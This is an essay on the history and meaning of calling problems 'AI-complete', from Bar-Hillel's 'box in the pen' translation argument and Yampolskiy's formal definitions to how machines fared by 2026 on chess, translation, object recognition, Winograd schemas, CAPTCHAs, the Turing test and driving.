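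The research agenda that Grosz and Davis edited in 1994 also fits the view that researchers postponed human-level AI. It proposed four kinds of system: realistic simulations, assistants for finding information, "project coaches" for engineers, and teams of robots. Limited versions were expected to be possible within five years, and full versions were at least one or two decades away. None was a human-level machine. The robots would work under human supervision, and the coaches would not need to be experts themselves. But the agenda was meant to help a defence agency choose research with practical applications, so its omission of human-level AI is weak evidence of the researchers' long-term hopes. It still described the nature of intelligence as one of the most profound scientific problems.

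The best evidence for dividing the problem comes from a report by Doyle and colleagues, a committee of eighteen researchers. They wrote that AI had made substantial progress by isolating subtasks of intelligent behaviour, such as learning, planning and vision, and that much current research was trying to "put the pieces back together". Nilsson had described a similar turn a year earlier in *Eye on the Prize*. He claimed that AI was at the start of another transition, towards programs of general, humanlike competence that would use the specialised programs as tools, much as people do.

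Both statements were partly hopes. Some programs in the 1990s combined two or three abilities, such as language systems that learned from examples, but most researchers still worked within one subfield. More than ten years later, a group at Stanford was building STAIR, a robot meant to fetch things, tidy rooms and talk to people. Nilsson quotes its web page, which described the combination of vision, planning, learning and language as a "distinct contrast" to a "30-year trend of working on fragmented AI subfields". The project could still present this combination as unusual in the late 2000s, which suggests that most work in the subfields remained separate.

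## What does it mean to call a problem AI-complete?

People who call a problem AI-complete think that it looks like one part of intelligence but that nobody will solve it completely without solving all of AI. They accept that researchers who work only on vision, language or planning can make some progress without the rest of intelligence, as those researchers were betting. If they are right about translation, for example, a researcher who works on nothing else can improve translation programs but never make one as good as a person. The term imitates "NP-complete", which has an exact meaning in mathematics, but it has had several meanings, most of them inexact.

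### The box and the pen

The idea is older than the term. Bar-Hillel (1960), in *A Demonstration of the Nonfeasibility of Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, argued that a machine working alone would not translate as well as a qualified person in the foreseeable future. His example was "The box was in the pen," a sentence that no reader finds difficult. In context, Little John has been looking for his toy box and is very happy to find it there. "Pen" can mean a writing tool or an enclosure for small children, and a translator into French has to choose between them because French has a different word for each.

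A reader gets the answer at once, but the reasoning behind it has several steps:

1. If one thing is inside another, the outer one must be bigger.
2. A toy box is much bigger than a writing pen and smaller than a playpen.
3. Nothing suggests that this is a fairy tale or a dream, where sizes might be different.
4. So the pen is almost certainly a playpen.

Grammar doesn't help, since "pen" is a noun in both senses, and a dictionary only lists the two meanings. The reader needs to know how big things are, which isn't in the sentence or the dictionary.

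In a 1949 memorandum that did much to start research on machine translation, Warren Weaver suggested that the meaning of an ambiguous word could be determined from enough of the words around it. Bar-Hillel replied that this is true for intelligent readers, because authors write for people who already know a great deal. He gave the example of a program that takes "pen" to mean the writing tool whenever it occurs near "inkstand". The program would be right about "The pen was in the inkstand" but wrong about "The inkstand was in the pen", although both sentences contain the same words.

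Bar-Hillel's colleagues usually asked why one couldn't simply give the machine the missing knowledge. He answered that the machine would need a "universal encyclopedia", which he called "utterly chimerical". People know infinitely many facts, in a sense. Someone who knows that there are eight chairs in a room also knows that there are more than five, fewer than nine, fewer than ten, and so on. People infer these facts when they need them instead of storing them all. Bar-Hillel granted that a machine might be able to make the same inferences, but he knew of no serious proposal for getting it to make them in the same circumstances as a person would.

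This is a good argument that dictionaries, grammar and neighbouring words were not enough, but a weaker one about what machines could ever do. Bar-Hillel wrote that no "existing or imaginable program" could work out what "pen" meant here, but his main objection to the encyclopedia was that nobody knew how to build one. He also didn't claim that a perfect translation program could do everything else people do.

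A programmer could tell a program that toy boxes don't fit into writing pens, but Bar-Hillel expected any such fix to fail on the next example, which would depend on some other fact. McCarthy later made the same point with his barometer example.

Bar-Hillel wanted people to build partly automatic translation systems, with a human editor to correct the output, and thought the hope of full automation was delaying them. He had already called full automation an unreasonable aim in a report to the US Office of Naval Research, *Report on the State of Machine Translation in the United States* (1959). Bar-Hillel (1962) was more pessimistic, writing that the quality of fully automatic translation would "never approach" that of qualified human translators, even for scientific texts. Oettinger (1963), who also worked on machine translation, called the critique too well known to repeat and agreed with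 its main outlines. These criticisms all came before the ALPAC report.

### Who called what AI-complete?

Writers usually credit the computer scientist Fanya Montalvo with coining "AI-complete" in the 1980s, but the evidence is thin. Yampolskiy's *AI-Complete, AI-Hard, or AI-Easy* (2012) took the attribution from an online encyclopedia. Others cite Mallery's *Thinking About Foreign Policy* (1988), an MIT paper on whether AI could help diplomats. Mallery thanks Montalvo, among many others, for conversations, but the footnote in which he uses the term doesn't credit anyone with it.

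Erik Mueller used the term "AI-complete" in March 1987, in a doctoral thesis at the University of California, Los Angeles, about a program that simulated daydreaming. In 1991 the term entered the Jargon File, a dictionary of programmers' slang, which traced it to MIT and Stanford. In 1992 Stuart Shapiro discussed AI-complete tasks in the *Encyclopedia of Artificial Intelligence*.

| Source | Task | Reason for calling it AI-complete |
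|---|---|---|
| Mueller, 1987 | Daydreaming | Whoever solved any one AI problem could solve all the others |
| Mallery, 1988 | Processing natural language | A full solution requires a full solution to AI |
| Jargon File, 1991 | Seeing, and understanding and speaking a language, as well as a human | A solution presupposes human-level intelligence |
| Shapiro, 1992 | Understanding natural language | It requires encyclopedic knowledge |
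| Shapiro, 1992 | Problem solving | Every area of AI consists of problems to solve |
| Shapiro, 1992 | Representing knowledge and reasoning with it | Together they are necessary and sufficient for general intelligence |
| Shapiro, 1992 | Vision | Interpreting an image may require general intelligence, and doing it correctly implies general intelligence |

The Jargon File calls the creation of a human-level intelligence the "strong AI problem", using "strong AI" in the loose sense fourteen years before Kurzweil's essay. It describes an AI-complete problem as "just too hard". It adds that every attempt to solve vision and language by 1991 had failed because of how much context and intelligence they seemed to need, even though they may look like separate modules.

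Shapiro's reasons vary in quality. Problem solving is AI-complete only because he defines it so broadly that it includes everything. His argument about language has a gap, because a system might have an encyclopedia's worth of knowledge and still be bad at planning or at learning a new skill. His argument about vision depends on taking "interpreting", in his phrase, "broadly enough".

The list of candidates kept growing, and by 2012 Yampolskiy could cite suggestions that included dreaming, common-sense planning, choosing the right sense of a word, and keeping biomedical vocabularies up to date. Researchers who have worked on a problem for years without solving it may be tempted to conclude that solving it would require solving all the others.

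### What NP-complete means

Suppose a hundred people are at a party, and the host has a list of which pairs know each other. The host wants to know whether there is a group of twenty who all know one another. If somebody proposes a group, the host can check it by looking up 190 pairs. But there are about 5 × 10^20 possible groups of twenty, so the combinatorial explosion rules out trying them all.

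NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a computer can quickly check a proposed solution. "Quickly" means in polynomial time, so the number of steps grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. At the party, a group twice as large has about four times as many pairs to check.

Now suppose the host wants twenty people who are all strangers to each other. A program can convert this problem into the earlier one by going through the 4,950 pairs on the list and swapping "know each other" with "strangers". Any group of twenty acquaintances on the new list is a group of twenty strangers on the old one, so anybody with a fast method for finding acquaintances also has a fast method for finding strangers. The conversion takes little computation, and the program can do it without first finding the group.

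A problem is NP-complete if it meets two conditions:

- It is in NP.
- A computer can convert every other problem in NP into it in polynomial time.

In 1971 Stephen Cook proved that every problem in NP can be converted into a problem about logical formulas. He showed that a formula can describe, step by step, what a computer does when it checks a proposed solution to any problem in NP. After that, people could prove another problem NP-complete just by converting a known NP-complete problem into it. In 1972 Richard Karp did this for 21 problems, including the one about acquaintances.

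A fast method for any NP-complete problem would therefore give a fast method for all of them. This is a theorem, and it holds whether or not such a method exists. Proving that a problem is NP-complete shows that it is at least as hard as every other problem in NP, but not that it is hard in itself.

The same kind of argument about AI would require an exact definition of the class of AI problems, and a way to convert one problem into another with little computation and no intelligence. If a person had to think hard to turn a question about tax law into a picture, and again to turn the result back into an answer, then a machine that recognised the picture would not have solved the tax problem.

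### Three claims under one name

People who call a task AI-complete may be making any of three claims:

- No machine can do the task as well as a person unless it has general intelligence.
- Anyone who had a machine that did the task could use it to do all other intellectual tasks.
- The AI-complete tasks stand or fall together, so a solution to one would bring solutions to the others.

Mallery and the Jargon File claim that solving an AI-complete problem requires general intelligence. Shapiro makes a stronger claim about language, concluding that a complete language system would be a complete intelligent system. Mueller claims that solving one AI-complete problem would solve the others. LessWrong, a discussion site, combines these claims by defining an AI-complete problem as one whose solution is "equivalent to" creating artificial general intelligence.

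Even if a task requires general intelligence, people might not be able to use a machine that performs it for anything else. Suppose Newell, Shaw and Simon had been right in 1958, and that only a machine with general intelligence could play chess well. The machine would still only produce chess moves, and its owner couldn't get it to write a letter. Its builders would presumably know how to adapt it, but that would take more work.

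Researchers might also solve these tasks at around the same time even if none requires general intelligence. One method could work for vision, translation and speech but still be of little use for running a company.

The two claims need different evidence. Showing that translation requires general intelligence means ruling out every possible program without it, including programs that work nothing like a person. A single specialised system that translated as well as people do would refute the claim. Showing that a translation machine could be used for everything else requires only one efficient way to convert any task into translation. Proofs of NP-completeness rely on conversions like this, so the mathematical analogy doesn't help show that a task requires general intelligence, which is what most people mean by "AI-complete".

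### Counting the human's work

In 2003 Luis von Ahn and colleagues, who were designing CAPTCHAs (tests meant to keep programs out of websites), proposed a definition of hard AI problems that Yampolskiy quotes. They defined an AI problem as a set of questions, the probability of each question coming up, and the correct answers, and required that some fraction of people be able to answer with a given accuracy. The problem is hard if no current program reaches the required accuracy within a time limit and AI researchers agree that such a program would be difficult to find. By this definition, a problem can be hard one year and not the next, whereas an NP-complete problem stays NP-complete even if somebody finds a fast method for it.

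Shahaf and Amir (2007), in *Towards a theory of AI completeness*, tried to include people in the mathematics by describing a human-assisted Turing machine, a computer that can ask a person questions while it works. In the simplest version, the person answers certain kinds of question correctly in a single step. In other versions, Yampolskiy reports, the person takes time to answer, is right only with some probability, or does better when paid.

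The work a method requires is then a pair of quantities, the human's work and the machine's, which *AI complete* writes as ⟨Φ_H, Φ_M⟩. Suppose a program translates a thousand sentences and asks a person about 150 that it finds ambiguous. If a new version asks about only 40, that is measurable progress, even though translation still isn't fully automatic. If the new version also uses a hundred times as much computing, the pair records this too, but doesn't determine which version is better.

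This approach fits what the sceptics had recommended. Bar-Hillel wanted an editor to correct the machine's output. Mallery expected a series of improving language programs on the way to a full solution. Meanwhile, people would rephrase texts into sentences the programs could handle, and would have to do this less as the programs got better. Both men thought that language required far more than the machines of their time could do, but that incomplete systems were still worth building.

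Shahaf and Amir wanted one measure of progress for the whole of AI, instead of a different one for each problem. The shared tasks of the 1980s and 1990s had given the field many separate scores. The University of Illinois research profile *Eyal Amir* reports his view that solving the elements of such problems in isolation "fails to address the underlying core computational issue". But counting human effort doesn't establish that such a core exists, and to establish that, one has to convert the problems into each other.

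### Yampolskiy's human oracle

Yampolskiy attempted such conversions. In complexity theory, an oracle is an imaginary device that answers questions of a certain kind, with no need to explain how it works. Yampolskiy's Human Oracle takes in one string of text or data and returns another. One version can do whatever any human being can do, and another gives the average of all human answers. Yampolskiy defines an AI problem as any problem that the Human Oracle can solve.

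The definitions then follow those for NP. A problem is AI-complete if it is an AI problem and a computer can convert every other AI problem into it in polynomial time. It is AI-hard if a computer that could call on a solution to it could quickly solve an AI-complete problem. An AI-hard problem may be beyond people. (Demasi and colleagues had suggested a similar scheme in 2010, with problems that require human-level intelligence and "AGI-Hard" problems at least as hard as any of those.)

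Yampolskiy's first AI-complete problem is the Turing test. To see how the conversion works, take Bar-Hillel's sentence and suppose that a machine can answer an interrogator as well as a person can:

1. A simple program receives the story about Little John, to be translated into French.
2. It puts "Please translate this into French" in front of the story and sends the whole text to the machine as the interrogator's next message.
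3. The machine replies with a translation.
4. The program passes on the reply as the solution.

The simple program contains no information about pens or French, and the computation it needs grows only in proportion to the length of the text. It could convert a chess problem, a legal question or a request for a proof in the same way. The conversion works because any question written as text can be a turn in a Turing test.

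Yampolskiy's proof is too easy to be very informative. The interrogator in a Turing test may ask about anything, so the test already includes every problem that fits into a typed message. The proof therefore amounts to saying that a machine that can answer every question can answer any particular one. Cook's result, by contrast, was surprising because a narrow-looking problem about formulas turned out to contain every other problem in NP.

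The Turing test also demands less than the more powerful version of the Human Oracle, which has every ability that any person has, because a machine can pass the test by resembling one ordinary person. In Turing's own example, the player asked for a sonnet declines, saying he never could write poetry. That is a convincing human answer, but anyone who had converted the problem of writing a sonnet into a Turing test would not get a sonnet. Requiring the machine to answer as well as the best human solves this problem. However, the test is then no longer quite Turing's, and the requirement is close to a definition of general intelligence.

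The term "polynomial time" is also less informative here than in mathematics. It describes how the number of steps grows as problems get larger without limit, but a human oracle made of real people could not answer a question a trillion pages long, because a person can read only a limited number of pages in a lifetime.

Bradford and Wollowski (1994) had earlier described the Turing test as an interactive proof, a mathematical procedure in which one party questions another to decide whether to believe it. They showed that the test can distinguish people from machines if human intelligence includes machine intelligence and no bounded machine can simulate human intelligence. But most people would like to use the test to find out whether a machine can simulate human intelligence, and the second condition already assumes an answer.

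### Questions, speech and programs

Yampolskiy moves on from the Turing test to tasks that sound narrower, such as answering questions. A program can turn each of the interrogator's remarks into a question, send it to a machine that answers questions, and use the replies to pass the Turing test. This works only if the questions can refer to earlier parts of the conversation. Yampolskiy thought machines could already answer isolated questions, since IBM's Watson had done remarkably well against human champions of the quiz show *Jeopardy!*.

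The next problem is understanding speech. A program can use text-to-speech software to read a written question aloud to a machine that understands speech, a conversion Shahaf and Amir had also used. If understanding a spoken question includes answering it, the conversion works, because the definition already includes answering. If the machine only transcribes what it hears, like the speech recognisers in DARPA's contests, it will return the question unanswered.

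Yampolskiy classifies computer programming as AI-hard, because a perfect programmer could be used to pass a Turing test. For each remark in the test, one could ask the programmer for a program that gives the reply an average person would give. The program would only have to print the reply, but the programmer would have to work out what it should be. Yampolskiy didn't call programming AI-complete, because some programming assignments may be beyond people. His example in 2012 was writing a program that passes the Turing test. Whether a problem is AI-complete by his definition therefore depends on what people have learned to do so far.

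He also used the idea of conversion to explain why chess is not AI-complete. A chessboard can't hold enough information to encode Bar-Hillel's four-sentence story. Even with no restrictions on the number or placement of pieces, 64 squares with 13 possible contents each would hold about 237 bits, or about thirty characters of ordinary text. Nobody knows how to set up a position in which the best move reveals what "pen" means, either.

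### From conversation to pictures

Vision is on nearly every list of AI-complete problems, but Yampolskiy placed it among the candidates that nobody had proved to be AI-complete. Suppose a machine could name everything in any picture as accurately as a person could. To prove that image recognition is AI-complete, one would have to show how to use that machine to hold a conversation.

Suppose the interrogator types, "My brother wants to borrow money again. Should I lend it to him?" A program could turn the message into a picture of the printed words, but the recogniser would only report those words, which doesn't answer the question. If the program instead drew two scenes, one in which the money changes hands and one in which it doesn't, the recogniser would describe both without recommending either. The program could also choose a picture whose correct label happened to be a sensible reply,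 such as a photograph of a sign that reads "Ask what happened to the last loan". But it would have to work out the reply before it could choose the picture, so the conversion would have answered the question before the recogniser was used.

A cleverer conversion may exist, but nobody has supplied one. People usually get around the difficulty by broadening the task. If "understanding an image" includes explaining why the people in it are quarrelling, or answering a question written on a piece of paper, then a machine that understands images can hold a conversation. Shapiro's argument about vision allows this broadening, and makes vision AI-complete by including conversation in it.

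Converting image recognition into a Turing test is easy. If the interrogator may send pictures, a program can take that role, send a picture and ask what it shows. But this only proves that recognising images is no harder than passing the test. Proving that it is as hard requires converting conversation into image recognition, and people who call the two problems equivalent often overlook which way the conversion has to go.

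There is also some evidence that vision doesn't require all other human intellectual abilities. Yampolskiy himself remarks that animals are as good as humans at visually understanding natural scenes. If he is right, creatures that can't hold a conversation are still capable of a large part of vision. Human vision may involve more, such as knowing what a wedding is, but then anyone who calls vision AI-complete has to say which part they mean.

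### A theorem, a conjecture or a warning?

Yampolskiy's result about the Turing test is a theorem if one accepts his definitions and repairs the test, but it is nearly true by definition. Calling translation or vision "AI-complete" is at best a conjecture, and usually an imprecise one, because people seldom say which version of the task they mean or which of the three claims they are making. According to LessWrong, people mostly use the term to convey how difficult a problem is, despite attempts to formalise it.

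Calling a problem AI-complete in that sense is a warning that success on ordinary cases is a poor guide to how much work remains. Bar-Hillel had given a good example of this mistake, the "80% fallacy". Suppose a Russian sentence has twenty words, many with several possible English translations, giving tens of thousands of combinations. A program settles sixteen of the words and leaves three possibilities for each of the other four, so only 81 combinations remain. Bar-Hillel expected the last fifth to take many times the effort of the first four fifths, with a few percent "beyond the reach of every conceivable effort". The fallacy is to infer from the small number of remaining combinations that the job is nearly done. Dictionaries and grammar can settle the easy words, but the others may depend on anything that people know.

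The remaining errors can also be hard to notice. Bar-Hillel discussed special dictionaries for fields such as chemistry, in which a Russian word nearly always has the same English meaning. A program using such a dictionary will choose the usual meaning even in the rare case where it is wrong. The result makes sense, so the human editor has no reason to suspect it. This is a problem for any system that asks a person about difficult cases, since the program has to recognise which cases are difficult.

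An engineer can act on this warning without believing any theorem about intelligence. They can test a system on unusual cases before trusting it, keep a person involved where mistakes would be serious, or choose a narrower task, such as translating weather reports instead of everything people write.

Calling a problem AI-complete can do harm if people take it as proof that the problem isn't worth working on. Many AI researchers in the 1950s might well have called chess AI-complete if the term had existed, and they would have been wrong. A problem can seem to require general intelligence when researchers just haven't found the right ideas yet, and the people working on it are not in a good position to tell the difference. The label is most useful when it comes with a precise definition of the task and a prediction that could turn out false, for example that no program will translate novels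 as well as a professional until some program can also do most other intellectual work.

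## What happened to the problems called AI-complete?

By 2026, machines matched or beat people on the usual tests for most of the tasks that researchers had called AI-complete. Some of these machines were specialised systems, although the term "AI-complete" implied that only a general intelligence could do so well. Others were general models that could do several of the tasks. A few of the tests also turned out to be much easier than the tasks they were meant to measure.

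### Chess

Chess is missing from the usual lists of AI-complete problems, probably because programs already played it well when the term came into use. But people had claimed that chess, too, required general intelligence. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter guessed that a program able to beat anyone at chess would need general intelligence, and that it might turn down a game because it was bored with chess and would rather talk about poetry.

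In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3½ points to 2½ over six games. It had lost to him 4–2 the year before. Its engineers had designed chips that did only chess calculations, and grandmasters helped them tune the way it scored positions. Deep Blue couldn't play draughts or talk about poetry. Chess is the only task in this section that computers have fully mastered. Programs on ordinary personal computers reached Deep Blue's level about ten years later, and no human player has a chance against the best of them today.

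### Translation

Bar-Hillel argued in 1960 that a machine working alone would not match a qualified translator, because a sentence like "The box was in the pen" can depend on anything people know. In 2018 Microsoft announced that its system had matched human translators on Chinese news. But its raters had judged one sentence at a time. When other researchers showed whole documents to professional translators, the translators preferred the human versions.

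The main contest in the field takes place every year at a conference called WMT. Its organisers pay people to translate the test texts, and for some language pairs experts then mark the errors in the human translation just as they do in the machines' output. Kim, Park and Kim (2026), in *REBEAL*, compared the resulting rankings. In 2022 and 2023 a human translation came first in five of six language pairs. In 2024 this didn't happen in any of the three pairs the experts marked:

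| Language pair, 2024 | Rank of the human translation |
|---|---|
| Japanese to Chinese | 2nd of 15 |
| English to German (two human translations) | 6th and 9th of 19 |
| English to Spanish | 8th of 15 |

Machines had beaten the translators the organisers hired, which is a weaker result than beating the best translators. In 2023 the human translation from Chinese to English came twelfth of sixteen, which probably reflects the quality of that one translation more than human ability. Across all the contests that Kim and colleagues examined, between 19 and 87 percent of the human-translated segments contained at least one error.

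The 2024 texts were also too easy. According to *Estimating Machine Translation Difficulty* (2025), human judges almost always gave the best system for each language at least 90 points out of 100. For the next contest, the organisers used a program to pick texts that machines were likely to translate badly. Even so, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, report that the human translation was in the top group for only six of fifteen language pairs. The best system overall was Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose model from Google. A specialised translation system, Shy-hunyuan-MT, won nearly every language pair when programs scored the translations but did considerably worse when people scored them.

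Machines still had trouble with transcripts of speech, non-standard writing, specialised terminology and grammatical gender. Literary texts were the easiest, which seems to contradict claims that novels are hard for machines to translate. But the organisers had too few literary texts to pick out the hard ones, and the English text was an amateur story from a fan-fiction site. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a machine would translate a difficult novel.

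In 2026 the organisers made the test harder again. *North Small Translate* (2026) describes a trial in which people marked one strong system's errors on the 2024 and 2026 texts. For widely used languages, the 2024 texts were nearly solved, but the 2026 texts were much harder. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) ranked the 2026 entries in 21 language pairs with an automated judge. People who translated from scratch had an average rank of 13.3, in the middle of the table, while people who corrected a machine's draft averaged 1.3, better than any machine. The judge was itself a language model and may give higher scores to translations that stay close to the original, so I wouldn't put much weight on the exact ranks. But if the result holds up, the best translations are produced when a person edits a machine's translation, as Bar-Hillel recommended.

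### Object recognition

The Jargon File listed vision as AI-complete in 1991. Researchers later tested one part of vision, naming the object in a photograph, in the ImageNet contest, which began in 2010. Programs had to sort photographs into 1,000 categories, and a program got a picture right if any of its five best guesses was correct. The best entry of 2011 was wrong on 26 percent of the pictures. In 2012 a neural network cut the error rate to about 15 percent, and in 2015 another reached 3.6 percent.

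The usual figure for human error on the same test is 5.1 percent. It comes mainly from one person, Andrej Karpathy, then a doctoral student at Stanford, who labelled 1,500 pictures after practising on the categories. A second person, who practised less, got 12 percent wrong. More than a hundred of the categories are breeds of dog, which most people can't tell apart, so the networks had lower error rates than people partly because the test required knowledge that ordinary sight doesn't.

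These networks were specialised systems whose only output was a label, and they were fragile. In 2019 researchers at MIT photographed household objects in odd positions, such as a chair lying on its back. Recognisers that had done well on ImageNet were 40 to 45 percentage points less accurate on these photographs.

Today's general models accept pictures as well as text and can discuss what is in them, which is much closer to what people meant by vision. But in 2025 An Vo and colleagues showed the leading models pictures of familiar things with one detail changed, such as a dog with five legs or an Adidas logo with four stripes, and asked them to count the legs or stripes. The models were right about 17 percent of the time, and most of their wrong answers were the normal number. Newer models may well do better.

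### Winograd schemas

In 2010 the computer scientist Hector Levesque proposed a test of common sense based on pairs of sentences like these:

- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too large.
- The trophy doesn't fit in the brown suitcase because it's too small.

In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too large," "it" is the trophy. In "The trophy doesn't fit in the suitcase because it is too small," "it" is the suitcase. People see this immediately, but only because they know that a thing must be smaller than a container to fit inside it. Such a pair of sentences is called a Winograd schema, after an example in Terry Winograd's thesis on SHRDLU.

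The sentences came in pairs to defeat shortcuts. A program that always chose the noun nearest to the pronoun, for instance, would get one sentence of the pair right and the other wrong. The testers planned to pick one sentence from each pair at random, so the program would get only about half of them right, no better than guessing. Levesque also ruled out pairs that a program could solve by counting which words occur together. He excluded "The racecar zoomed by the school bus because it was going so fast", for example, because "racecar" and "fast" often appear in the same text.

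*The Defeat of the Winograd Schema Challenge* (Kocijan, Davis and colleagues, 2022) reports that people get about 95 percent of the schemas right. At the only formal competition, in 2016, the best of six programs got 58 percent on a preliminary round of similar sentences. In May 2019 a language model reached 72.5 percent on a standard set of 273 schema sentences, and by November another had reached 90.1 percent. Researchers had trained both models on ordinary text and then on sentences resembling the test. In 2020 GPT-3 got about 88 percent without that second step, though some of the schemas had probably been in the text it learned from. The test is now too easy to be useful for comparing leading models.

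Levesque and his colleagues, several of whom wrote the 2022 paper, had hoped that a program able to do this would have common sense. They concluded that it didn't follow, and they were frank about why:

- **Some schemas broke the rules.** One sentence says that Joe has sold his house and bought a new one, and "will be moving out of it on Thursday". People write "moving out of his old house" far more often than "moving out of his new house", so counting phrases is enough. Other researchers found 37 sentences of this kind among the 273.
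- **The task was small and always the same.** Anyone could collect thousands of similar sentences and train a model on them, and the model might not be able to use what it learned for anything else.
- **They assumed that machines would have to do it the way people do.** People use knowledge about suitcases, but it turned out that a model could pick up enough patterns from a huge amount of text.
- **They didn't ask for explanations.** These are hard to score, and the appeal of the test was that anybody could score it.

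In an e-mail of February 2011, Hofstadter warned them that the challenge would produce ultra-clever brute-force techniques "without solving the problem of understanding whatsoever". He had been wrong about chess, but Kocijan and colleagues admit that he was right this time.

I think that verdict was fairer in 2022 than it is now. The paper suggested harder tests, such as reading a long document and answering open questions about it, or carrying out a new task from spoken or written instructions. Language models now routinely do both, though not always reliably. Their performance on these tasks is better evidence of common sense than success on the schemas, which was weak evidence.

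### CAPTCHAs

A typical early CAPTCHA was a line of distorted letters that the visitor to a website had to type. In 2003 von Ahn and colleagues argued that such puzzles would be useful whether or not anyone could write a program to solve them. If nobody could, websites could use them to keep bots out, and if somebody could, that person would have solved a hard AI problem. They hoped that even spammers would end up advancing AI, much as people trying to break codes have advanced number theory.

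The first part of this happened quickly. In the same year Greg Mori and Jitendra Malik at Berkeley used a method from object recognition research to read 92 percent of the puzzles of one popular type. This was the kind of method von Ahn would have wanted, but they also took advantage of the puzzles' limited list of fewer than 600 words. In 2014 Google reported that a neural network could read the company's hardest distorted text with 99.8 percent accuracy. Websites moved on to grids of photographs in which the visitor clicks on every traffic light or bus. In 2024 researchers in Zurich solved all of Google's puzzles of this type with a standard object detector they had trained on street scenes.

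All of these were specialised systems, and none of them supports the argument of 2003 very well. Google had developed its network to read house numbers for its maps and then tried it on CAPTCHAs, so progress in AI broke the puzzle, rather than the puzzle leading to progress in AI. Spammers also had a cheaper method, paying people a dollar or so to solve a thousand puzzles, which the argument overlooked by assuming that they would need a program.

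New types of CAPTCHA puzzle were still difficult for general models in 2025. *Open CaptchaWorld*, a collection of twenty current types, includes tasks that take several clicks or drags. People solved 93 percent of its puzzles, and the best AI agent solved 40 percent. Agents have become much better at using websites since then, so the gap is probably smaller now. Many websites have replaced puzzles with checks on how a visitor behaves.

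### The Turing test

A CAPTCHA is a Turing test with a computer as the judge. The original Turing test, which has a human judge, is the only task that Roman Yampolskiy claimed to have proved AI-complete.

For decades the only programs that did well at the Turing test were specialised chatbots with a good cover story. In 2014 the organisers of one contest announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed because it had convinced a third of the judges that it was a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, but few researchers were impressed. In a later study, *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2024), participants talked to one partner at a time. They judged GPT-4 to be human in 54 percent of conversations, compared with 67 percent for real people.

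Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, went back to Turing's three-player arrangement, which is harder for the machine because the interrogator can compare it directly with a person. Each interrogator used a split screen to exchange typed messages with a human and a machine at the same time, and after at most five minutes had to say which was the human. The 284 players, who were students in San Diego and people recruited online, played 1,023 games. Some of the language models got only basic information and an instruction to convince the interrogator that they were human. Others also got the persona of a shy young person who knows a lot about internet culture and uses slang. Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, added a fifteen-minute version.

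| Machine | Persona? | Chosen as the human, 5 minutes | Chosen as the human, 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | Yes | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5 | Yes | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 | Yes | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 | No | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5 | No | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s | No | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o | No | 21% | Not tested |

A machine that nobody could tell from a person would score 50 percent. GPT-4.5 with a persona scored higher, meaning that interrogators picked it as the human more often than they picked the actual person. Turing predicted in 1950 that in about fifty years an average interrogator would be right no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes. Against GPT-4.5, interrogators were right 27 percent of the time. ELIZA, which only follows simple rules about keywords, scored low, which shows that the interrogators weren't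 just guessing.

Jones and Bergen say that giving the model a persona isn't cheating, since every program needs instructions of some kind. But they think it is significant that the models did much worse without one. Bergen told Dolan (2026), in *Modern AI is often judged to be more human than actual humans*, that the models could appear human but were perhaps less able to work out how to do so.

A bigger problem is that interrogators made small talk in 61 percent of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12 percent. Not knowing something was among the best clues that a player was human. Jones and Bergen conclude that the test measures how humanlike a machine seems more than how intelligent it is. Yampolskiy's proof requires a machine that can answer any question at least as well as a person, and five minutes of small talk is far too little to test that.

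*Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) describes a later test in Finnish, where the researchers had expected the language and culture to make imitation harder. The judges' final verdicts were right in 17 games, wrong in 16 and undecided in 3. That looks like chance, though with so few games the judges' real accuracy could have been anywhere from about 35 to 68 percent. In *Inverse Turing Bench* (2026), Hager, Rathi and colleagues had programs judge 557 pairs of conversations from the San Diego experiments. The human interrogators had identified the real person in 55 percent of these pairs. Claude Opus 4.6 did so in 78 percent, and GPTZero, a commercial detector that works from how predictable the words are, in 89 percent. This suggests that the machines' messages differed from people's in ways the interrogators often missed.

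### Driving

Driving was a late addition to the lists of AI-complete problems. Elon Musk, whose company Tesla sells cars with driver-assistance software, said in 2022 that full self-driving would require solving AI for the real world. In DARPA's first race for driverless cars, in 2004, no vehicle got further than about seven miles on a desert course of more than 140 miles. Five vehicles finished the next year's race.

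By 2025 Waymo, owned by Google's parent company, was carrying paying passengers in several American cities without a driver. Its researchers compared 56.7 million miles of this driving with the record of human drivers in the same areas, and estimated that Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes that caused serious injury. The company was judging its own product, but it had to report its crashes to the government, and the difference is large. The software is specialised. It drives only in areas that Waymo has mapped in detail, and it can request advice from remote staff when a situation is unclear.

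In December 2025 a power cut put out the traffic lights in much of San Francisco. The company's driverless cars were designed to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent requests to remote staff for confirmation. So many requests arrived at once that the replies were delayed, and cars stood still at junctions and held up traffic. Human drivers rarely need help with a dark traffic light. In the same month the company recalled its software because cars had repeatedly driven past stopped school buses, which human drivers also do.

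### Were specialised systems enough?

The simplest conclusion is that the tasks were wrongly labelled AI-complete, because specialised systems did them without general intelligence. The table shows how each task relates to this conclusion and to two other interpretations of the record.

| Task | Did a specialised system match people on the usual test? | Can general models do it? | What is still difficult? |
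|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Yes | Yes, but specialised programs are stronger | Nothing |
| Translation | Not clearly | Yes, and they lead | Poor transcripts, unusual writing, terminology |
| Object recognition | Yes | Yes | Familiar things with something changed |
| Winograd schemas | Only by adapting a general model | Yes | Nothing in the test itself |
| CAPTCHAs | Yes | Some of them | New types of puzzle |
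| Turing test | No | Yes, with a persona | Long or expert questioning, which is untested |
| Driving | Yes, in mapped areas | Little evidence so far | Rare events on the road |

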